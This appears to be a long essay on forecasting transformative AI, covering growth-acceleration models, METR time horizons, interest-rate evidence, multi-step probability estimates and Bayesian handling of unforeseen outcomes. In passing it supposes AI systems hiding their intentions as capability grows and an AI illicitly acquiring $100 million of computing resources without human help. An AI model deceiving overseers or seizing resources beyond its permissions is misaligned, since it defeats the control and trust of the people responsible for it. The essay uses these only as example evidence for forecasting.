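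The data don't settle on their own how much weight a forecaster should give each model. Hanson reported an average error of 10% for the simplest accelerating curve, far worse than for his own models. Roodman objected, in the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, that hardly anyone in this debate says how the errors should behave if the model is true. Without that, there is no likelihood and so no likelihood ratio between the models. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, added that a model with three separate modes has more adjustable numbers, so its prior probability is spread over more possible versions, and the version that fits best had a low probability to begin with.

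Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes but points out that this doesn't rule out an explosion. If every growth mode lasts for a similar number of doublings and is over a hundred times faster than the one before, all future modes together take a finite time. Output in Hanson's model therefore also becomes infinite within that time if nothing interrupts growth.

### How much the early figures can bear

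Nobody measured world output in the distant past. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC is an estimated population of four million multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. The population database he used to judge reliability gives margins of error of 100% for that date, 75% for the year 1 and 25% for 1700. Published population estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but scholars have often copied or adjusted one another's numbers, so this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be if the estimates were independent.

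Such errors affect Roodman's forecast less than his choice of which years to include. The median predicted year of the explosion stayed between 2043 and 2050 when he raised and lowered every figure in line with its margin of error, but ranged from 2041 to 2060 when he changed the years included.

Hanson's forecast is more fragile because he had only two figures from before 10,000 BC. One of them, a population of half a million in about 750,000 BC, seems to be a mistake. Roodman found that the area and population density given in the original source imply nearly ten million people. The Metaculus essayist also notes that the hunting phase may have been only a tenth as long as Hanson assumed. If output still doubled as many times in that phase, growth sped up about 25-fold between hunting and farming, rather than 250-fold. A 25-fold speedup from the industrial growth rate would mean a doubling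 time of three months instead of nine days.

Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, questioned whether growth had been accelerating steadily before the Industrial Revolution. When he fitted a version of the accelerating-growth equation to population up to 1700, the data were consistent with exponents from about −0.2 to 0.5, a range that includes both 0, which means constant growth, and values high enough to produce explosive growth. He thought the data were too poor to settle the question and gave more weight to historians' accounts of how farming and industrial societies differ.

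Christiano replied that if population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same rate would have produced 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. That is far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up at some point. But he also noted that if the figure for the year 1 is wrong and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, which is much easier to believe. The case for early acceleration therefore depends heavily on one population estimate with a 75% margin of error.

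Separate regions may provide more cases, which would help. Garfinkel collected radiocarbon studies suggesting that population growth sped up independently in several regions as they took up intensive farming. Christiano suspected that researchers had dated the start of intensive farming by looking for the point where growth increased, which would make the link between the two partly circular. Roodman considered fitting his model to separate continents but found the records for Africa and the Americas too sparse.

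### The slowdown since about 1960

Roodman's model has the most trouble explaining recent decades, which have the best data. A defender can answer that growth depended on a feedback loop that has since broken. Karnofsky describes the loop in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes: more ideas lead to more output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. He considers the historical data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with this account. The loop broke in the twentieth century, when people in most countries began to have fewer children as they became richer, so more output no longer led to more people.

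In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) uses this change to explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth of the last 150 years in the richest countries. If AI systems could do the work of people, companies could turn output into more workers by building computers, and the loop would start again.

This reply is plausible, but it changes what the forecast is about. On Davidson's account, growth will accelerate if someone builds AI that can replace human labour, not just because the economy has reached a certain size. The growth record is then evidence about what would follow from such AI, but offers little evidence about when it will arrive. A forecaster who wants a date for AGI still needs another source, such as the record of ambitious technologies.

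Other economists doubt that even modern growth is exponential. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, increases by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. If productivity rises by 2 a year, it grows by 2% when it is at 100 but by only 1% when it reaches 200. In *Is Growth Additive*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found strong evidence for the same pattern across countries and periods. Their Bayesian comparison favoured the additive model even when they gave it a low prior probability.

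These results concern productivity rather than total output, so they don't directly contradict Roodman's. But they suggest another way to divide up the past. In Philippon's model, the yearly increase in productivity itself rose around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Those dates give two waits, of 180 and 100 years, followed by 96 years without a change. The formula for exponential phases, with years in place of doublings, then gives a 22% chance of another such rise in the next 50 years. That probability is fairly high, but the rise would be much less dramatic than Hanson's next mode, because productivity would still grow by a constant amount each year.

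### Bottlenecks

Many economists doubt that fast progress in one part of the economy can speed up the rest. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*, William Nordhaus tested whether information technology was about to produce explosive growth and concluded that it was not. Whether it can do so depends on how easily computing can replace other inputs. If computing can't replace them easily, the inputs that improve slowly will hold back total output.

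Hanson's formula for combining modes shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a is −1, which means that output requires both contributions, and each contribution starts at 1. Total output is then 0.5. If computing makes the new contribution a million times larger while the old one stays the same, total output rises only to just under 1. If a were 1, total output would rise from 2 to about a million.

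Hanson's estimates of a are both positive, but they don't answer the objection, because he estimated them from the two occasions on which a new mode did take over the economy. A fast-growing activity that runs into a bottleneck never becomes a mode, so it doesn't appear in his table. Hanson himself says that such activities have been common and have almost always slowed as they came up against the size of the whole economy. When he wrote, computer hardware had been doubling every year or two for decades without any comparable change in world growth.

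The list of growth modes therefore leaves out failures, like a list of only the technologies that succeeded. It can show how large a successful transition tends to be, but not how often fast-growing technologies transform the economy.

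## What can be learned before the event

A forecaster who wants to move far from Davidson's estimate of a 4.6% chance of AGI by 2036 needs evidence from AI itself, or from the behaviour of people with money at stake on it. Much of the news about AI may not help her.

A piece of evidence changes a forecast only if its probability differs between the rival hypotheses. Suppose Carla is considering two models of the next ten years. Both assign the same probabilities to the price of computing, test scores, investment and everything else she can observe through the end of 2035. In the first model, transformative AI arrives in 2036, and in the second it never arrives. Carla gives the first model a 10% probability. Every likelihood ratio before 2036 is 1, so her probability for the first model will still be 10% on the last day of 2035.

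Now suppose the first model gives an 80% chance of reaching some milestone, such as an AI system that can run a large software project alone by the end of 2028, and the second gives 20%. If the milestone is reached, Carla's odds go from 1 to 9 up to 4 to 9, and her probability rises from 10% to 31%. If it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 1/4 and her probability falls to 2.7%. If the second model had given the milestone a 70% chance, reaching it would have raised her probability only to 11%.

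### Evidence that fits both sides

The critic who compared worldviews to programming languages in 2026 thinks forecasts of AI catastrophe mostly resemble Carla's first situation. The critic calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same value from the available evidence, and considers the risk of a large asteroid impact canonical but not the risk of catastrophe from AI.

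The critic argues, in part, that the record so far fits both camps. Pessimists expect years of better AI before a disaster, and optimists expect the same years with no disaster to follow. The critic calls this evidential screening, because the shared record screens off the quantity in dispute from anything people can observe.

Economists call the result partial identification, meaning that the data narrow a quantity to a range but don't determine its value within that range. Suppose the risk is 80% under the pessimist's models and 5% under the optimist's. Anna gives the pessimistic models a weight of 90%, so her overall estimate is 72.5%. Ben gives them 10% and gets 12.5%. If all the evidence to date has a likelihood ratio of no more than 2 in either direction, Anna's updated estimate must be between 66% and 76%, and Ben's between 9% and 19%. The evidence can't make their estimates agree,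 and their weights come from their priors.

The critic also argues that some news moves the camps in opposite directions. Suppose a company's new model finds many unknown security flaws in widely used software. A pessimist may see a dangerous capability arriving early, while an optimist may see a company finding the flaws before criminals do. Bayes' rule allows both reactions, because the probability each person assigns to the news depends on her other beliefs about AI companies.

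How long such a disagreement lasts depends on how much of the news widens it. Suppose Anna's odds are 1,024 times Ben's, or ten doublings, and each piece of news widens or narrows the gap by one doubling. If one piece in ten widens it, they will agree after about 12 or 13 pieces on average. If four in ten do, they will need about 50, and if 49 in 100 do, about 500. If more than half of the news widens the gap, they will probably never agree.

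### Whether known mechanisms are enough

One reader replied with an example about aliens whose planet has never been hit by a meteor. They see one the size of the Moon heading straight for them through their telescopes. They know physics and geology, so it would be absurd for them to call the chance of extinction unknowable. The reader thought AI was similar, since people on both sides of the debate argue from models of algorithms, economics and politics that others can check against a huge amount of everyday evidence.

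The critic agreed about the meteor. The aliens have seen gravity act on other objects, so they already know what process produces an impact and need only measure this meteor's path. With AI, people disagree about the process itself. More data won't settle that disagreement unless the rival accounts predict different data. If they predict the same data, even unlimited computing power wouldn't help.

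This answer is right about the logic, but it depends on the factual claim that the two camps predict the same observations. The critic states this as a condition and doesn't test it against actual forecasts from each camp. If pessimists expect AI systems to hide their intentions more often as they become more capable, and optimists expect the reverse, then results from experiments on today's systems have a likelihood ratio other than 1. The ratio may still be close to 1, since behaviour in a test might not carry over to far more capable systems.

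As a remedy, the critic proposes that the camps agree in advance on a precursor, an observable event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on which way it should shift their estimates. One suggested precursor is an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources without human help. If the chance of this within ten years were 50% under the pessimist's models and 5% under the optimist's, seeing it happen in that time would multiply the odds in favour of the pessimist's models by 10. Ben's estimate of the overall risk would rise from 12.5% to about 44%.

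### The date and the outcome

The argument is much stronger for how transformative AI would turn out than for when it will arrive. A forecast of catastrophe by 2040 combines the two:

P(catastrophe by 2040) = P(arrival by 2040) × P(catastrophe by 2040 | arrival by 2040)

A forecaster who thinks transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives, puts the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%. If rapid progress leads her to raise the chance of arrival to 60%, the overall chance triples to 6%. She is right to be more worried, but she has learned nothing about whether transformative AI is dangerous, and the 10% depends on her prior as much as before.

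There is far more evidence about the date of AGI. Someone who expects it within five years and someone who expects it in a century should disagree about what AI systems will be able to do next year, and one of them will turn out to be closer. The difficulty is inferring the date of AGI from what those systems can do.

### The indicators of 2025 and 2026

The indicator that forecasters use most is the time horizon, published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR's figure for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR warned that it can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its present tasks.

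Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. AI companies also measure how much of their research is done by AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

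None of these indicators measures how close AGI is, so a forecaster who uses one needs a bridging assumption about what level of it corresponds to AGI. Epoch AI's index, for example, doesn't define a score for AGI. If she thinks the right score is 180, the trend reaches it in about a year, and if she thinks it is 220, in nearly four. Anthropic's 26% needs a different assumption, about how AI's share of the work affects the pace of research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would go ten times as fast. AI's share can therefore rise a long way before the pace of research changes much, unless AI takes over the tasks that are delaying all the others.

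AI's effect on speed is hard to measure directly because nobody knows how long the same work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI had language models estimate this for work in the public code repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, using data up to mid-June 2026. Epoch AI considers the results suggestive of a speed-up but not causal evidence.

Forecasters can also count the same progress more than once. Suppose each of the three indicators has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of AGI by 2036. If they were independent, the combined ratio would be 64, and a forecaster at 10% would move to 88%. But a better model tends to raise all three. If the second and third add nothing to the first, the combined ratio is only 4, and she should move to 31%. The right answer is probably somewhere in between, and she has to judge how much the second and third indicators add.

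### How the threshold moves the date

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, uses METR's time horizons to predict when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's original model uses assumptions about time horizons to determine how much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder requires. The forecasters have to decide how long a task an AI system must be able to complete before a company would make that choice, and nobody has observed a company in that position.

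The table shows how much depends on this decision. It starts from 16 hours in March 2026 and extends two trends to three possible thresholds. METR's figures for 2019 to 2025 give a doubling time of about seven months, while the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimate a recent doubling time of about four months.

| Time horizon that the event is assumed to require | If the horizon doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
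|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | Summer 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| Ten years of work (20,000 hours) | Summer 2029 | Spring 2032 |

More testing can narrow the difference between the columns, but it can't settle which row a forecaster should use. Because growth is exponential, a threshold ten times higher delays the date by only 13 months at the faster pace, so the forecast is less sensitive to the threshold than it might seem, as long as the trend continues. The forecast also assumes that a long enough horizon is sufficient, which it may not be, because METR's tasks are easier to score than most real work. An AI system might manage year-long tasks of that kind and still be unable to replace an engineer who spends half her day finding out what colleagues want.

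Three months after AI Futures Project published its model, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. The first reason the update lists is a switch to version 1.1 of METR's measurements, so part of the change came from revised measurements.

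The next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), made the dates only slightly earlier and reported somewhat more confidence because the model and evidence had improved. In the online discussion, one participant doubted how much anyone could infer from estimates of how far AI speeds up coding, given how little is known about the present speed-up or its trend. An Automated Coder is still not transformative AI, so a forecaster of the latter needs at least one more inference, from automated programming to a transformed economy.

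### Splitting the event into steps

A forecaster can also break the event into steps, some of which have precedents. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) for AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten steps that must all occur by 2043 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had occurred.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
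|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
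| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives 0.4%. The method works best on the last step. If a severe depression happens once every 200 years, the chance of one in 20 years is about 10%, and if half of such depressions would delay AGI past 2043, the chance of derailment is 5%. Anyone can check the historical rate and dispute the assumption that half would cause such a delay. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe the first two steps, by contrast, as "hard to say".

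The usual objection is that the steps depend on one another. Multiplying their probabilities is correct only if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded, which people find difficult to imagine properly. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one where AI is easy and each of the ten steps has a 95% chance, and one where it is hard and each has a 20% chance. Taken separately, every step has a 57.5% chance, and multiplying ten of these gives 0.4%, as in the table. But the true chance of all ten succeeding is 30%, nearly all of it from the easy world. After one success, the chance of the next is 82%, and after two it is 92%.

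Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but say that they used conditional probabilities. For example, in a world on the way to transformative AGI, they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today. They also expect a higher risk of war and regulation, because other countries and workers would feel threatened, so dependence doesn't always raise the overall probability. The example of the two worlds shows that failing to use conditional probabilities could change the answer by a factor of 75, but it doesn't prove that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made that mistake.

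They also considered whether AGI might arrive by a route that skips a step, and defined the steps broadly to avoid this. Removing the robot step would raise their forecast only to 0.7%. Cheaper computing would raise it more. They expected AI to do little to speed up progress in hardware, but someone who disagreed might raise the probability of the running-cost step to 60% and that of the production step to 80%, which would bring the forecast to 2.6%.

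The list also helps show how much a piece of news should change the forecast. If researchers had completed both software steps, the forecast would rise from 0.4% to 1.7%. A person who accepts the other eight numbers should therefore treat even complete success in software as evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 4. Someone who treats the same progress as nearly decisive must think that the remaining steps are easy, or that AI will complete them itself.

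### Interest rates

Financial markets might already have combined all this evidence. Chow and colleagues argue that investors who expected transformative AI would push up real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either way they lend less, and borrowers have to pay more. In its simplest form, the relationship is

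r = ρ + g / σ

where r is the real interest rate, g is the growth of consumption, ρ is how much people prefer the present to the future, and σ is how willing they are to shift spending between years. The risk of extinction works like a higher ρ. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

Interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI soon, whether they expect it to cause extinction or faster growth. Rates are therefore evidence only about the date and can't show whether investors expect abundance or disaster. Share prices are a poorer guide, because extinction would make shares worthless while faster growth could push their prices either way.

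Data from ordinary times give the prediction some support. In samples of up to 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that when expected growth rose by one percentage point, real interest rates rose by about half a point on average. But changes in expected growth explained no more than about 10% of the changes in rates.

In the Mercatus Center podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said the American 30-year real interest rate was 2.75% on 31 March 2026. That was the highest in 20 or 25 years, but far below what he would expect if markets foresaw 30% growth. He accepted that a rise in growth to 5% would be hard to detect from real interest rates.

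A moderate chance of transformative AI would be hard to detect as well. Suppose there is a probability p that, by the time a bond pays out in T years, its owner will be either dead or so rich that the money hardly matters. Investors will then pay less for the bond by a factor of about 1 − p, which raises its yearly interest rate by about

−ln(1 − p) / T

For a 30-year bond that would otherwise pay 2%, a 20% chance raises the rate to only 2.7%, a 50% chance to 4.3% and a 90% chance to nearly 10%. The rate Halperin quoted is therefore strong evidence that investors were not nearly certain, but it can't be used to tell a 20% chance from none unless one knows to within less than a percentage point what the rate would have been without AI.

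The theory also has exceptions. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues themselves note that if growth brings new goods that people badly want, extra money could stay valuable however rich they become, in which case expecting such growth wouldn't raise rates. The same would be true if people cared only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's. Expecting extinction would still raise rates under either assumption.

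Even if a forecaster knew exactly what investors believe, the investors might be wrong. In the post that became their article, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low long-term interest rates that either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets are badly underestimating it. A forecaster who already trusts markets will lean towards the first conclusion, and one who already expects AI soon will lean towards the second, so low rates are further evidence that each side can fit into its own view.

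Changes in interest rates when news arrives might be more informative than their level. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined American government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released AI models. Long-term rates fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 dates when the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier. Over a window of 15 trading days either side of each release, chance alone would produce a result this large about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many kinds of bond. Over 30 days either side, the figure was 13%.

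This is the opposite of what the simple theory predicts. If the theory is right, each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Other possible explanations are that good news about AI enriches people who save a lot and want safe bonds, or that it makes government debt look safer by improving the government's finances. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell these explanations apart with their data. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, adds that rates fell when companies kept a model's weights private and rose when they published them.

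The market movements suggest that investors take large effects from AI seriously. But a forecaster can't get a likelihood ratio for the arrival of transformative AI from them without first choosing an economic model, because the model determines whether a rise or a fall counts as evidence for it.

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) report that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, were due to spend about twice that in 2026, and risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. They infer from this spending that the firms expect rapid economic growth, though with a lot of uncertainty. Bond investors and technology executives may disagree, or the executives may be betting on an outcome they consider possible but not likely.

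### Updates in a predictable direction

Many people who follow AI have become more confident of its importance with each new model, and some expect this to go on. A consistent forecaster can't expect her probability to rise on average, because her present probability must equal the average of her possible future ones, weighted by how likely each is:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E)

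Carla, for example, gives her milestone an overall chance of 26% (80% of her 10% plus 20% of her 90%). Her estimate therefore has a 26% chance of rising to 31% and a 74% chance of falling to 2.7%, and the average weighted by those chances is her current 10%. If she expected her estimate to be 31% whether or not the milestone occurred, it should already be 31%.

A forecaster can still predict the direction in which her probability will probably move, as Carla can when she expects to become slightly more sceptical. But she can't expect a rise that isn't balanced by the chance of a fall. Suppose she thinks AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2070 and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Her probability of such a catastrophe is then 8% today. It will probably rise as AGI gets closer, but only up to 10% if she learns nothing else. If it reaches 50%, either she has seen something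 that surprised her or her earlier figure was wrong.

The rule also limits how likely large changes and repeated swings are. The chance that a probability will ever double can't exceed 50%, and the chance that it will rise tenfold can't exceed 10%. A forecaster at 20% has at most a 2/3 chance of ever reaching 30%, and from there at most a 7/8 chance of returning to 20%, so the chance that she will make the round trip ten times is less than 0.5%. People whose estimates change with their mood often break this rule.

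Median dates are harder to judge in this way, because the rule applies to the probability of a fixed claim, such as an Automated Coder by the end of 2028. If the hazard rate is known and constant, the median date moves a year later with every year that passes without the event, and a consistent forecaster knows this in advance. The AI Futures Project gave its first update of 2026 the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Its dates then moved earlier twice in a row. This doesn't show whether its forecasts were consistent, since two revisions in the same direction are common even when nobody could have predicted either.

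A forecaster who notices that she has broken the rule shouldn't keep her old estimate just to look consistent. In 2021 one researcher put the risk of catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the kind of AI that could cause it would be developed at 65%. Together these estimates implied that, once such systems existed, he would be about 92% sure that catastrophe would be avoided. When he imagined facing them, he realised he would be much less confident. He more than doubled his estimate of the risk soon afterwards, and concluded that he had probably been wrong the first time.

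## Outcomes nobody listed, and ranges in place of single numbers

Bayes' rule can only move probability between possibilities that a forecaster has listed, so it gives none to an outcome she never thought of. A listed possibility that starts at zero stays at zero.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that very advanced AI could lead to only two outcomes, economic growth above 30% a year or human extinction, and assigns them probabilities of 70% and 30%. She then observes something that had only a one in 1,000 chance under either outcome. The likelihood ratio is 1, so Bayes' rule leaves her probabilities unchanged. The rule compares the two outcomes only with each other, so it doesn't show her that both explain the evidence badly.

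Encountering an outcome nobody listed differs from judging an event impossible and then seeing it happen. The mathematician Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, gives the example of a traveller in new terrain who expects to see crows and comes across a giant panda. She had no earlier belief about pandas to revise, and may find the panda quite plausible once she has seen it.

### Keeping some probability for new kinds

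In 1838 the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed setting aside some probability for kinds of outcome that nobody has listed. Zabell shows that drawing balls from an urn can generate De Morgan's probabilities. The urn starts with one black ball and one ball of a different colour for each known kind of outcome. Each drawn ball goes back with another of the same colour, unless it is black, in which case it goes back with a ball of an entirely new colour. The urn always has just one black ball, so new colours appear less often as it fills up.

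If the forecaster lists no kinds in advance and gives the black ball a weight of θ, with every other ball weighing 1, the chances after n draws are

P(next is a new kind) = θ / (n + θ)

P(next is of kind j) = nⱼ / (n + θ)

where nⱼ is the number of times she has seen kind j. These chances also follow from a formula that the geneticist Warren Ewens published in 1972. When θ is 1, the chance of a new kind is 1 / (n + 1). It starts at 100%, as it should, because the first thing anyone observes is always new.

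If each of the 70 years since 1956 counts as one observation, the rule gives a 1.4% chance that next year will be of a new kind, and a 12.5% chance that at least one of the next ten years will be. Sevilla and Erdil's time-invariant rule gave the same 12.5% for AGI, but the figure here covers anything new, and AGI would be only one example.

De Finetti's exchangeability doesn't apply directly, because the forecaster can't assign probabilities to sequences of outcomes she has no names for. She can still record which observations were alike. Zabell uses a theorem that the mathematician John Kingman proved in 1978. It applies to people who judge two groupings equally probable whenever their groups have the same sizes. With four observations, for example, "only the first and third match" would be as probable as "only the second and fourth match". De Morgan's rule then follows from a prior that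 Zabell considers the natural one for ignorance about kinds.

The forecaster still has to choose θ. Lowering it to 0.1 reduces the chance of a new kind of year next year to 0.14%, and raising it to 10 increases the chance to 12.5%. A record of 70 years all of one kind has a 1.4% chance if θ is 1 and a 62% chance if θ is 0.1, so such a record would favour the lower value. But the number of kinds depends on how finely she sorts the years. Zoologists have conventions for telling species apart, but nobody has an agreed test for whether 1995, when the web was spreading, was the same kind of year as 1956.

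The rule also handles permanent change badly. If next year were of a new kind, the rule would give a 97% chance that the year after would be like the old ones. A forecaster who expects a lasting transition can use the rule to estimate the chance of a surprise, but not to predict what happens afterwards.

The rule also doesn't show what the new kind will be. Zabell argues that it makes no sense to give a probability to a particular species before anyone has thought of it. The 1.4% is the combined probability of everything nobody has imagined. People have been describing AGI for decades, so the rule is more relevant to its unexpected consequences than to its arrival.

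### When someone thinks of a new possibility

Once someone has described a new possibility, the forecaster can add it to her list. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2010) proposes a rule for doing this. Its examples include Columbus, who could have planned for shipwreck or for reaching India but not for finding an unknown continent.

In their model, a state specifies what every available action would lead to. With two actions and two possible consequences, there are four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. Karni and Vierø show that, under certain conditions on how a person's choices before and after the discovery fit together, the old states keep their relative odds:

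P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B)

Suppose the forecaster who gave 70% to growth and 30% to extinction now thinks of a third outcome, in which a few governments use AI to take permanent control but growth stays ordinary. If she gives this 20%, the other two fall to 56% and 24%, which keeps their odds at 7 to 3. The name "reverse Bayesianism" fits because Bayes' rule would take her back to 70% and 30% if she later ruled out the new outcome.

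The rule gives her no reason to choose 20% rather than 2%. Karni and Vierø accept that their theory doesn't settle this, and reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't settle the choice of prior either. The comparison is fair, but it means that the rule postpones the problem of choosing a prior.

Whether the odds should stay the same also depends on how the new possibility relates to the old ones. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to AGI this century through present methods and 40% to no AGI, then learns of another route to AGI that she had never considered. If she adds it at 20% and keeps the old odds, her total for AGI becomes 68%. But if by "no AGI" she had meant only that present methods would fail, she should divide the 40% between the new route and no AGI. An even split would raise her total to 80%. Karni and Vierø have a similar splitting rule for the discovery of a new action, which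 divides each old state into several more detailed ones.

In *Learning under unawareness*, Grant, Meneghel and Tourky (2022) assign a specific weight to a new outcome, but only once someone has observed it. They assume that the weight added by a first observation depends on the length of the record and not on what the outcome is. If the observer's starting beliefs count as two observations, an outcome that first appears in year 71 receives a weight of 1/73, or 1.4%. The method doesn't help with an outcome that people have imagined but never observed.

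### Valuing "none of the above"

A person who expects surprises may want to allow for them in advance. In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014), Karni and Vierø add an outcome called "none of the above" and give it both a probability and a value, which represents how much someone fears or welcomes the unknown. For example, suppose two patients are each choosing between an old medicine whose effects are well known and a new one that might have unforeseen effects. Even if they agree on all the probabilities, they could choose differently because one of them dreads surprises more.

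Learning of an unlisted outcome can lower or raise the probability a forecaster reserves for outcomes still missing from her list. Explorers who mapped a new region left less of the Earth to discover, but physicists who discovered atoms found that they had more to learn than they had thought. If a forecaster reserves 10% and then learns of an outcome that deserves 6%, she could lower her reserve to 4%. She could also raise it to 15%, because the discovery showed that her list was less complete than she had assumed.

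Giving every unforeseen event the same value is rather crude. *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities for Modelling Unforeseen Events* (Bordley, 1993) instead gives an unforeseen event the average value of the listed events it most resembles. Suppose a government reserves a 10% probability for unforeseen events, with 6% for those resembling both rapid growth and mass unemployment and 4% for those resembling a catastrophe. It would then plan as if rapid growth and mass unemployment were each 3 percentage points more likely, and catastrophe 4 points more likely.

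This makes the reserve usable, but the government can't divide the 10% without some idea of what the surprises will be like. Bordley assumes that if an event resembles nothing on the list, every decision turns out equally well. That assumption is convenient, but such an event might be exactly what a government should prepare for.

### Holding a range

A forecaster who can't justify any one prior could keep a whole set of them, update each by Bayes' rule and report the range of results. The statistician Peter Walley published a well-known version of this, the imprecise Dirichlet model, in 1996. As in Davidson's formula, the prior consists of imaginary observations. Their total number, s, is fixed, but the forecaster allows every possible division of them between success and failure. After k successes in n trials, the chance of success on the next trial lies between

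k / (n + s) and (k + s) / (n + s)

If the event has not occurred in 70 years and s = 2, the range for its probability next year is 0 to 2/72, or 2.8%. The table gives the upper limits for three values of s. The lower limit is always 0.

| Imaginary observations (s) | Highest chance next year | Highest chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 23.3% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 71.7% |

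Walley's range stays the same however many kinds of outcome the forecaster lists, which is a clear advantage over Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace's rule gives an outcome that has never occurred a chance of 1/72 if she lists two kinds and 1/80 if she lists ten.

But its limits come from extreme priors. The lower limit comes from being practically certain in 1956 that the event would never happen, and the upper limit from being practically certain that it would happen in the first year. Few people would defend either view. The lower limit also stays at zero until the event happens. The first success would raise it, but only for forecasts of later trials, which a one-off event doesn't have.

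### Belief inertia

The forecaster might also want to avoid choosing s, and so allow every positive value. The upper limit after 70 failures is s / (s + 70), which is above 99% when s is 7,000 and approaches 100% as s grows. The range is therefore still 0 to 100%, and it would be the same after 70,000 failures, even though every prior in the set responds to the evidence. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

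Anna and Ben's disagreement about the hazard rate is another example. Anna started with a 10% probability that the hazard was 1%, and Ben started with 90%. After 150 quiet years, these probabilities fell to about 3% and 70%. Someone who allows every prior from 10% to 90% therefore ends up with a range from 3% to 70%. If she allows every prior strictly between 0 and 100%, her range stays the same, because some prior leads to each probability in it. A prior of 99.74%, for instance, becomes 99%.

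To learn anything, she has to exclude some priors at the start, and no finite record is enough to determine which ones. Choosing s = 2 is one way to exclude them. A range therefore lets her avoid an arbitrary number only if she makes other assumptions, though these may be easier to defend than a single prior.

Epstein and Schneider offer a different remedy, in which the forecaster calculates how probable each theory made the data and drops any that falls below a chosen fraction of the best. Suppose her theories are all the possible fixed yearly chances of AGI. A yearly chance of p gives 70 years without AGI a probability of (1 − p)^70, which is highest when p is zero. If she sets the cutoff at a tenth of the best, her range becomes 0 to 3.2%. If she sets it at a thousandth, the range becomes 0 to 9.4%. If she keeps only the best theory, she concludes that AGI will never happen. The test overcomes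 inertia, but she has to choose how strict to make it.

### Learning and acting under ambiguity

Economists call a situation ambiguous when people don't know the odds. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg pointed out that people would often rather bet on an urn whose contents they know than on one whose contents they don't, whether black or white wins. No single probability explains this. If they thought black was less likely in the unknown urn than in the known one, they should think white was more likely there and prefer the unknown urn when betting on white.

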